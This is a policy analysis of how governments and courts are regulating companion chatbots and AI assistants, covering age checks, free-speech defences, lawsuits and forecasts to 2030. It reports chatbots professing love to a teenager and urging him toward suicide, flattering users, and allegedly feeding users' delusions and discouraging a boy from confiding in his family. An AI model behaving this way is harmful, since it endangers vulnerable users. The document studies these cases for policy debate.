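Governments outside the United States have mostly used broader laws to limit chatbots. Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in February 2023, when no country had a law on companion chatbots. It found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did nothing to stop children, even those who mentioned their age. Under European privacy law, it ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million and found that its new age checks were still deficient.

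Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred AI systems from manipulating people, or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break this rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, companies must also tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act has no special category for companion chatbots. A regulator using the manipulation rule against one would have to show that significant harm was likely, and the evidence for that is still limited.

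Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes in September 2025 that took effect in March 2026. A companion chatbot that can produce sexual material, or material encouraging self-harm or suicide, must first check that its user is an adult, and a company that ignores the rule risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Because the codes focus on content, a chatbot that only tells a 14-year-old that it loves her can comply with them, though it would break the law in New York.

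China's internet regulator proposed something closer to New York's approach, with much more supervision. Its draft rules of December 2025 on "humanlike" AI services would require:

- a pop-up reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use
- a human to take over the conversation when a user speaks of suicide
- a guardian's consent before a minor uses a chatbot for emotional companionship
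- an official security assessment once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 a month

China's draft rules barred companies from designing a service to replace people's social lives or letting it imitate an elderly user's relatives. They also barred content that endangers national security or spreads rumors. A rule that makes a company watch for signs of despair can also make it watch for political dissent, so China's experience may be a poor guide to what a democracy could enforce.

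### How well can companies tell a child from an adult?

Nearly all these rules depend on knowing who is under 18. California takes the easiest route. A company can treat everyone as a child. Otherwise, it must use an age signal from the phone's or computer's operating system or app store or, if it can't get one, the age determined under the state's law on addictive feeds. Under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, the signal starts with the age someone enters when setting up the device, with no document required. Even if a parent sets up a child's phone honestly, the signal will be wrong when the child uses an older relative's phone.

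New York doesn't accept users' word that they are adults, so companies will need documents or an age estimate. Estimating age from a face is quick, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2024 that the best of six programs was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photos, an improvement on 4.3 years in 2014. The programs almost always did worse on women's faces than on men's.

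An average error of three years matters a great deal near the age of 18. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve around a person's true age. A company can let in everyone who looks 18, or it can let in only those who look 25 and ask everyone else for a document:

| True age | Passes if the cutoff is 18 | Passes if the cutoff is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 90% |

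The higher cutoff keeps out nearly all 16-year-olds, but it also makes nine in ten 20-year-olds show a document. These figures are rough, and newer programs do better, particularly on young faces. Better programs reduce the problem but don't remove it, because some 17-year-olds look older than some 19-year-olds.

The Meta settlement shows what regulators currently consider good enough. It allows age checks to mistake up to 3% of those under 16 and 10% of older teenagers for adults. About 16 million Americans aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot, if the Youth AI Safety Institute's 77% figure is right. Checks that only just met Meta's limits would let roughly 900,000 of them through as adults. Mistaking adults for children would affect more people, since about 130 million American adults use chatbots and each 1% misclassified would be 1.3 million people.

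The rules can still be useful despite these errors. A check that stops 94% of teenagers would be far stricter than most that Australian teenagers have faced so far. Mistakes also matter more under stricter rules. Under California's rules, an adult whom the company mistakes for a child loses some features and gets a time limit, while under the GUARD Act she would lose the companion entirely until she proved her age.

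### What age checks cost in privacy

The KIDS Act doesn't explicitly require age verification, but Mullin argued that it would push companies to verify ages. They would need to know which users were teenagers before facing a lawsuit, and would probably turn to driver's licenses, passports and face scans, Roll Call reported.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. A similar leak from a chatbot company could be worse, because it might link people's names to their conversations about an affair or an illness.

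New York's law tries to reduce this risk. Companies must delete age information immediately after checking it, unless another law requires them to keep it. They must also offer at least two ways to verify age, one of which either works without a government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The GUARD Act would let companies keep the data for as long as reasonably necessary to verify age or comply with the law. Since it would also make them repeat the checks, some would have a reason to keep much of it.

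The alternative is to infer a user's age from behavior. OpenAI began doing this on ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the times of day a person is active, how old the account is and how the person uses it. Adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. Most adults will never have to prove their age, but the company has to analyze every user's habits to identify minors.

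Age checks may also stop some people from asking for help. Sophie Rottenberg told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, and someone in her position might not want to link her passport to that conversation. Nobody has measured how many people age checks deter, and some of them could be better off not using the chatbot.

### When users move elsewhere

A teenager turned away by one chatbot company can go to another. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations in late 2025. Presumably some of its young users moved to general assistants, some moved to smaller companion apps, and some gave up, but there are no public figures on how many did each. Most adults who use AI for companionship do so on general assistants, according to Kirk and colleagues. A law that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of the behavior that worries legislators, which is a good argument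 for the broad definitions in California and New York.

Moving from a companion app to a large assistant might make a teenager safer, because OpenAI and Google have more to lose and more money for safety work, but Common Sense Media's failing grade for ChatGPT for Teens suggests that the gain may be small. Moving to an obscure foreign app would probably be worse. New York's law applies to companies outside the state that serve users inside it, but collecting a penalty from a company with no American office or bank account would be hard. Italy took more than two years to get from an order to a fine, even though it was pursuing a known company.

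Limits on chatbots are hardest to enforce for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model itself and anybody with a suitable computer can run it without the developer's involvement. All the American laws impose duties on whoever provides a chatbot to a user. California's definition covers "a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state", and New York's is similar. These definitions clearly cover a company that builds an app on an open-weight model. But when a person runs the model privately at home, there is usually no company to check her age, enforce a time limit or notice that she is suicidal.

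A court might decide that a developer who published a model for download also made a companion chatbot available. But the developer couldn't carry out most of the resulting duties, because it can't see the conversations or change copies that people have already downloaded. A rule aimed at developers would have to apply before publication. For instance, it could require them to train a model to respond safely to talk of suicide, although others can retrain the model afterward.

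It is hard to say how much running models at home weakens these laws. Prohibition could not stop people from fermenting alcohol at home, but beer drinking still fell by about 70% because most people would not go to that much trouble. Running a good model at home takes a fairly powerful computer and some patience, while a free assistant is already on nearly every phone. For the next few years, most children will probably keep using company-run chatbots, and state attorneys general can enforce the law against those companies.

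## Will courts treat a chatbot's words as speech or as a product?

Chatbot companies can challenge these laws in court with a defense that brewers never had, because their product consists of words and they can invoke the First Amendment. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, a state that regulates what it writes will usually have to show that the rule serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass that test. New York's ban on chatbots flattering minors would face it, as would most of the state's other feature rules.

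Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar who favors protection, thinks most injury suits would fail too. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026), he argues that plaintiffs would have to prove incitement, meaning that the speaker intended to cause imminent illegal acts and was likely to succeed. Speakers almost always win under that rule. In 1988 a California court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

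If a chatbot is a product like any other, a jury can ask whether the company could have made it safer.

### The Garcia order

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had been talking to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. It told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful to it. In their last exchange he asked what would happen if he came home to it right away, and it urged him to.

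On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the suit. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) goes through her order claim by claim. Conway let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, that the company had been negligent, and that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for assisting the company. She treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design, but not where it was about the ideas its characters expressed.

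The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. Futurism reported that she thought the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left open whether the output was speech, and the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

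Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. This right could matter a lot because a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on readers' rights when it struck down a law that required Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. But the right helps a chatbot company only if the chatbot's output is speech.

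A defendant in federal court normally can't appeal a ruling like this one until the case ends. FIRE, a free speech group, asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early decisions about a new medium shape the law that follows. Conway refused in July 2025. Six months later, the defendants agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others.

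The case settled without setting a binding precedent. Other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning, but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind them, and the appeals court that could have made a binding rule for Florida, Georgia and Alabama never heard the case. Conway also decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, were enough for the suit to continue.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI now faces far more litigation than Character.AI did:

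| Who is suing | What they allege | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| The parents of Adam Raine, 16, and about a dozen others | ChatGPT encouraged suicide, self-harm or delusions | Judge appointed lead lawyers, August 2026 |
| The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | ChatGPT fed his paranoia | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, April 2026 |
| Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University | ChatGPT helped the gunman plan | OpenAI asked for dismissal, September and October 2026 |
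| Florida | Deception, negligence and a defective product | State asked for an injunction, September 2026 |
| Eight other states | Deception and misuse of children's data | States sued, October 2026 |

None of the rulings in the table settles whether ChatGPT's output is speech. The Raines sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped their case with other California suits. A year after they sued, the judge in charge was still choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In the Soelberg case, the judge decided only that the suit could run alongside one by the estate of Soelberg's mother, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

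These suits could matter more for adults than the new state laws do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among eight of the California cases. Three of the dead were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, and the other two were 16 and 17.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. It filed ten claims in June 2026 and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September, ruling that the state's consumer protection claims did not belong in federal court (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

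Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the injunction would also target ChatGPT's use of first-person language and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. An order restricting first-person language would be hard to defend if ChatGPT's output is speech. If a judge granted the restriction on minors, Florida would ban them from using a general assistant without a vote by its legislature.

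The other eight states are making a safer argument. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge, that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, including to parents. The First Amendment doesn't protect a company that misleads its customers about what it sells, so the states could win on this charge even if everything ChatGPT writes is protected speech. The states' deception claims against Meta avoided its legal protections in a similar way.

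### Speech or product?

The best argument for protecting chatbot output as speech is that governments could otherwise dictate what chatbots say. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that without protection a state could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. The law professor Eugene Volokh told the same publication that emotional manipulation doesn't make chatbots special, because most great literature manipulates its readers. He does not want a jury deciding that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide too positively.

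Calvert also thinks Conway's ruling was wrong. The words a user reads in a chatbot's answer have meaning, whoever or whatever wrote them.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing Character.AI, replies that nobody is speaking, because a chatbot's output is a statistical process that doesn't communicate any person's thoughts. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who doubted that a platform's moderation is a human's expressive choice if the platform leaves the decisions to AI. But companies train chatbots to have particular values and manners, and the more carefully they do so, the easier it is to call the output the company's expression.

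The law professor Mary Anne Franks makes the stronger point that speech can still be illegal. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, in texts and phone calls, to kill himself. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her First Amendment defense.

Garcia's case seems more like Carter's than like *Romeo and Juliet*. The play is the same for every reader, while the chatbot was answering one boy who had talked to it about suicide. Branum's warning is much more persuasive when applied to statutes, since a legislature that can ban flattery could later ban a political opinion. A court could accept both arguments by letting juries judge how a company treated a particular user while closely scrutinizing laws about what chatbots may write.

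Whether a chatbot is a "product" is a separate and less important question. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. ChatGPT can resemble either the book or the charts, depending on what the user asks.

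OpenAI argues in the Florida State University cases that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Even if it wins that argument, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence, as K.G.M. did when she beat Meta and YouTube. If plaintiffs lose on the First Amendment, however, their product liability and negligence claims would probably both fail.

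### Who wrote the words?

Section 230 covers only information supplied by "another information content provider," and the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. When ChatGPT writes a paragraph that no user or other website published, OpenAI's model has created it, so the paragraph seems to fall outside Section 230. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a 2023 hearing, when he said that AI can generate poetry and polemics that go beyond choosing among other people's content.

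A company can reply that the model learned from text by millions of other people and writes only in response to a user's prompt. This argument works best when a chatbot summarizes a web page. It may also help Character.AI a little, because users write the descriptions of many of its characters. It is weak when the chatbot writes an original message to a suicidal teenager.

The two defenses are also hard to combine, because a company that claims the output as its own speech under the First Amendment will struggle to call it somebody else's under Section 230. A federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok in 2024, ruling that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. The suit concerned the death of a 10-year-old who had tried a dangerous challenge. A chatbot company can partly avoid the problem by relying on its users' right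 to receive speech.

Bloomberg Law reported in October 2025 that no company had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. OpenAI cited it the following month in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. The First Amendment, however, is a more serious threat to these suits.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

OpenAI's main defense against the Raines is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the death, with exceptions for those responsible for a vulnerable person, such as hospitals and jails.

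The Raines respond with the same transcripts. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They also point out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to cut off conversations about self-harm the same way (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). This comparison is an argument for a design defect, because OpenAI already knew how to build the safer design.

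A California jury would probably apply the same "substantial factor" test as in the K.G.M. trial, so it would not have to find that ChatGPT was the only cause. OpenAI will also struggle to argue that it could not foresee such conversations, since it published an estimate of how many users have them. But each family has to prove its own case, and the 100 referrals could persuade a jury that OpenAI did what it reasonably could.

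### What is the user responsible for?

OpenAI also blames misuse. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it pointed out that its terms bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar everyone from bypassing its safeguards. It can tell a jury, as the cigarette companies did, that an adult who kept using its product chose to do so.

That argument is much weaker for a 16-year-old, particularly when the company didn't check his age. It also depends on the user being able to judge the risk, and several plaintiffs say that ChatGPT damaged their judgment by confirming their delusions. If a jury blames the user, the effect depends on the state. California reduces the damages by the user's share of the fault. Since 2023 Florida has barred most plaintiffs from recovering anything for negligence if they were more than half to blame.

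Bystanders are the hardest plaintiffs to blame because they had no part in the conversations. They include Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, and the people shot at Florida State University. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Gun makers made a similar argument before Congress protected them.

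The defense weakens once someone has warned the company of a danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

### Bills that would settle it

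In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers. Judges would no longer have to decide whether software is a product. In 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal sponsored a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote.

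Congress can amend Section 230 with an ordinary vote, but it can't override the First Amendment by calling speech a product, so the AI LEAD Act would leave the companies' best defense in place.

Other proposals would protect the companies. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some suits over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, if the developers publish information about how the models work. It would not protect the developers of companion apps, whose users are not professionals relying on them for work.

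The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress go further in one respect, proposing that states not be allowed to penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress counted lawsuits as penalties, developers would get protection much like what gun makers got in 2005, and the victims of the Florida State University shooting could lose their cases. The Raines probably would not lose theirs, because suicide isn't a crime.

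## Which rules should we expect for companion chatbots and for general assistants?

Courts have not yet decided whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, so a forecast has to allow for both answers. The comparison of twelve earlier decisions suggests that governments tend to tighten limits on a product when its victims seem not to have chosen the risk and no legal protection prevents the limits. This pattern suggests that the limits on chatbots will depend much more on whether the user is a child or an adult than on whether the chatbot is a companion or an assistant.

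### Scoring the four cases

| Case | Traceable harm | Unwilling victims | Organized defenders | Legal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companions, minors | No | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Companions, adults | No | No | No | Undecided |
| Assistants, minors | No | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Assistants, adults | No | No | Yes | Undecided |

The first column is "no" throughout because researchers still dispute the typical harm from chatbots, even though transcripts tie some individual deaths closely to a conversation. Assistants have organized defenders because Google and OpenAI can pay for years of lobbying and lawsuits. Specialist companion apps have hardly any defenders, and the large companies that also make companions could drop them without losing much.

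None of the twelve earlier decisions tightened limits for people who seemed to have chosen the risk, so the rule predicts few new limits for adults. Limits on companion chatbots for minors are harder to predict, because no earlier case combined disputed harm and unwilling victims in a product that had neither defenders nor a shield. The comparison includes an untested assumption that such a product would face stricter limits, and companion chatbots may be its first test.

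### Estimates to 2030

The figures below are our judgment about the United States at the end of 2030. We count a regime only if federal law, state laws or court-approved settlements apply it to at least half of the Americans in the group. For adults, we don't count a notice that the chatbot isn't human, a crisis protocol or a one-time age check as restriction, because adults still get the same product.

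| Case | Ban | Restriction | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions, minors | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Companions, adults | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Assistants, minors | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Assistants, adults | 1% | 15% | 84% |

Half is a high threshold. Ambrose lists nine states, including California and New York, whose laws require chatbots to refer suicidal users to help, and only about 27% of Americans live in them. But states are passing chatbot laws quickly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, counted 16 states that had done so by the end of July.

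### Companions for minors

Legislators rarely vote against bills to protect children from companion chatbots. New York's legislature passed its law unanimously, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), and the GUARD Act also cleared its Senate committee unanimously. The closest precedent is the drinking age of 21, which let adults keep drinking and restricted teenagers, who had no lobby.

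The 25% for a ban is roughly the product of two guesses, perhaps a 35% chance that Congress or enough states will pass a ban covering half of American minors and a 70% chance that it would then survive in court. The 10% for normalization is lower than the chance that the Supreme Court strikes down most feature rules, which is about one in four, because age checks and settlements over deception could still protect most minors.

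Feature rules are more likely than a ban partly because some sponsors have retreated from bans. Senator Jon Husted's first CHAT Act would have kept minors off AI companions unless a parent registered the account. His second version, from July 2026, lets users state their own age and puts protective settings on minors' accounts, as Ambrose describes. The CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, also relies on parents. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called that bill an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive First Amendment challenges, which many state laws on children's online safety have not.

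A restriction may have nearly the same effect as a ban. New York's law prohibits a chatbot from flattering a child, claiming to have feelings or bringing up what the child confided in earlier conversations, which removes most of what makes it a companion. If other states copy that law, children could effectively lose companion chatbots, though the table would still list the laws as restrictions.

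If the full Senate passes the GUARD Act, the chance of a ban should roughly double. The amended bill also avoids one of the main obstacles to federal action because it would leave state laws in force. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) criticizes this, but leaving those laws in force makes the bill easier for states and child-safety groups to support.

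### Assistants for minors

Instagram had wealthy defenders and its harm was disputed, but its owner still accepted time limits, overnight blocks and age checks for users under 18. Assistants are moving toward similar limits, and a settlement between OpenAI and the states suing it could spread them faster than Congress would.

The Virginia study gives legislators a reason to include general assistants in companion chatbot rules. It concluded that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because the risks come from the underlying technology and design. Industry groups use the same overlap to argue against such rules. In Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills*, the head of Chamber of Progress, which Google helps fund, opposed the bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed,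 arguing that its definition would fit almost any AI tool.

Exemptions are the main reason for doubt. If more states excuse chatbots built into larger services, as the bills that Transformer compared would do, a startup's companion chatbot could face strict rules while the chatbot inside a search engine faces none.

A federal law overriding the states would do more damage to this forecast. In March 2026, a small play-money market, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, put the chance at 24%, counting even a law that displaced only some state AI rules. The chance is probably far lower now, with only a few weeks left. Good Judgment Open asked, in *Will the proponent of the California AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*, whether the ballot measure backed by OpenAI would collect enough signatures, but the measure's sponsors put it on hold. Neither question is about which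 regime chatbots will end up under.

Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January, which may make Congress more willing to pass a national standard. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) still expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. The Trump administration has also asked Congress not to override state rules that protect children from chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*. Federal preemption therefore threatens rules for adults more than rules for children.

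### Companions for adults

Sports betting is the closest match here. Most customers suffer little harm, a minority suffer a lot, and legislators see all of them as adults who made a choice. Federal policy has also steered states away from rules for adults. The Virginia study found that several states focused on minors because President Trump's executive order made an exception for child safety.

The comparison with betting does not hold for state revenue. New York would have to replace a billion dollars a year if it banned betting, but no state budget depends on companion chatbots. A legislature that wanted to protect adults from these chatbots would therefore have less financial reason to hold back.

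Some people want chatbot rules to protect adults too. The Virginia study found documented harm among adults as well as minors and recommended measures to protect everyone from extreme harm. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the privacy group EPIC, would limit manipulative companion features for users of any age by restricting the use of personal data. Two House Democrats introduced a People-First Chatbot Act in July 2026, and their party will soon control the House.

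Large verdicts for the families of adult users could change this forecast, particularly if companies then agreed to settlement terms that covered adults. Three of the five people who died in the consolidated California cases were adults, so juries may hear such claims.

### Assistants for adults

Social media is the obvious precedent. After two decades of complaints, the limits in Meta's $17 billion settlement apply only to users under 18. Adults who use ChatGPT for work would resent limits meant for lonely teenagers, and the White House treats general-purpose AI as part of its race with China.

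The greatest threat to this forecast would be harm to bystanders, since second-hand smoke led governments to restrict adult smokers. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoia, was a bystander, and so were the people shot at Florida State University. A few more such cases, with transcripts read aloud in court, could change the answer on unwilling victims from "no" to "yes".

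The 84% covers only rules about emotional and personal harm. Congress or the states could still restrict assistants because of hacking or biological weapons, and the history of alcohol and gambling is a poor guide to those restrictions.

### China, the European Union and Australia

China will probably restrict companion chatbots for adults as well as children, because most of its December 2025 draft rules cover users of every age. Chinese companies can't rely on a court to strike down such rules as limits on speech.

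The European Union is likely to rely on age limits and liability. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. A new directive on defective products applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software and includes medically recognized psychological harm as damage, so Europeans won't need years of litigation to establish whether a chatbot is a product. But a family will still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused the injury.

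Australia seems the most likely of the three to ban companion chatbots for everyone under 16 or 18. It has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and it already sets age limits for some companions and for social media accounts. The best reason to expect it to hesitate is that its social media law has had weak early results.

### Should companies have to prove that a companion is safe?

Drug makers must show that a drug is safe before they sell it. The law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, wants the same rule for companion chatbots. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion has working safeguards, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators now treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use, but Bernstein would have them consider its effect on health instead.

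Bernstein considers recall more urgent than approval because many companions are already on the market. The Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency could order a harmful companion withdrawn until its maker fixed it. She expects the agency to use this power rarely, because makers of cars and medical devices recall most faulty products themselves, knowing that a regulator could force them to. Car makers now fix some defects with software updates, and a chatbot company could do the same. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with a companion.

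In her view, laws like New York's and the GUARD Act are already recalls, since a company can return to the market for minors once it has redesigned the product. She argues that these laws could be enforced against foreign companies because Apple and Google could remove their apps from American stores, and payment processors could refuse them, as they do with illegal gambling sites. She thinks only a common standard will work, because a company that made its companion less addictive on its own would lose users to its rivals.

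The last argument is persuasive, but approval before sale would be slow. Bernstein's earlier Brookings article, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), estimates that a drug takes about nine years to reach the market and a medical device about seven. By comparison, GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less than two years.

Shorter trials could answer some of her questions. A company would need roughly 3,100 volunteers, half of them without the chatbot, to show that a companion doesn't raise loneliness by more than 0.10 standard deviations, about the effect Zhao and colleagues found for assistants. A large company could afford that. Ruling out a modest rise in suicide attempts would take hundreds of thousands of people, which hardly any company could manage.

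Bernstein is also too confident about the courts. She writes that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech, but Judge Conway only postponed the question, and her order binds no other judge. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require government permission to speak. If chatbot output is speech, requiring approval before sale would be harder to defend than ordering a recall after proven harm.

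Legislators might adopt only half of her plan, requiring approval for new companions without creating a power to recall existing ones. The 2009 tobacco act required a strict review for new products but let cigarettes already on sale stay on the market, which suited Altria. Approval without recall would protect today's companions from safer rivals in the same way. There is perhaps a 5% chance that most companions will need federal approval before sale by 2030. A recall power is more likely, at around 15%, since 42 attorneys general have already asked companies to accept something like it.

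### Is the alarm a moral panic?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, says that politicians are repeating the mistakes they made with earlier technologies. Ambrose, who wrote its longest statement of this case, accepts that some children have died after conversations with chatbots. But she argues that comparing chatbots to cigarettes is misleading, because scientists have proved that smoking causes cancer and no comparable proof exists for chatbots. She adds that every cigarette contains the same dangerous chemicals, while chatbots can differ greatly from one another.

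ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* also argues that bans would hurt teenagers who use companions to practise social skills or get support at night. Ambrose adds that a shortage of mental health workers affects more than 122 million Americans, and that one in eight adolescents asks chatbots for mental health advice. She prefers a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's, so that companies don't have to check every adult's age.

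She is right about the evidence, but in the twelve earlier decisions, the strength of the evidence did not predict well what governments did.

Her defense of flattery is less convincing, because people can like products that are bad for them, such as cigarettes. She cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred flattering chatbots even when the advice was bad, and concludes that bans on flattery would remove something users like. Bernstein cites what is almost certainly the same study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, for the opposite purpose.

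ITIF doesn't want normalization for children, either. Ambrose supports crisis protocols, notices on paid content, parental controls over rewards and standards for therapy chatbots. Since even the think tank that objects most strongly to bans accepts these rules, a future with almost no rules for minors looks unlikely.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades, because people and organizations adapt slowly. They prefer ordinary institutions and resilience to drastic new controls. On this view, chatbots would get the usual product liability, consumer protection and rules for particular uses.

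The forecast for adults is close to that. But a technology can be normal in their sense and still be heavily regulated, as cars and medicines are. Their argument about slow adoption fits companionship badly, because a hospital has to reorganize its work before AI changes much, while a lonely 14-year-old needs only a phone to start talking to a chatbot. They could reply that adoption figures exaggerate how much people use AI. Surveys partly support this, since about half of American adults use chatbots but at most 14% use them for companionship or emotional support.

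### Leaving it to lawsuits

Some scholars prefer lawsuits to new statutes. In TechRadar's *Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool*, the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero argues that lawsuits are more nimble than detailed regulation because courts can apply broad doctrines to products that no legislator foresaw. Emotional dependence, for example, could count as a product defect. She also suggests using unjust enrichment, a doctrine that lets courts take away profits a company made unfairly at someone else's expense. It would suit cases where millions of people each suffered a small harm, although she concedes that it is hard to say when ordinary profit-seeking becomes unjust.

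Lawsuits will probably shape the rules for adults more than statutes will. But smokers sued for forty years before a cigarette company paid one of them damages, and Congress ended most suits against gun makers with a single law. Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, so a new companion app could launch without the limits its rivals had accepted. Gordon-Tapiero herself thinks that lawsuits should work alongside regulation and that education matters more than either.

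### Where the comparisons fail

Unlike a cigarette maker, a chatbot company can change every copy of its product overnight. Legislators can therefore demand a better design instead of a ban, which is the main reason restriction is the most likely outcome for minors. But a careless company can weaken its safeguards just as quickly. Bernstein argues that OpenAI loosened its handling of conversations about suicide, apparently under pressure from competitors. An inspector who approved a chatbot in March may not know how it behaves in June.

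Chatbots also do far more good than cigarettes, even on suicide, where people fear the worst. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can check those reports, but they make an outright ban harder to justify. Cars may be a better comparison than any of the five products. Car crashes kill around 40,000 Americans a year, and governments respond with licences, seat belts and crash tests because almost everybody needs to drive.

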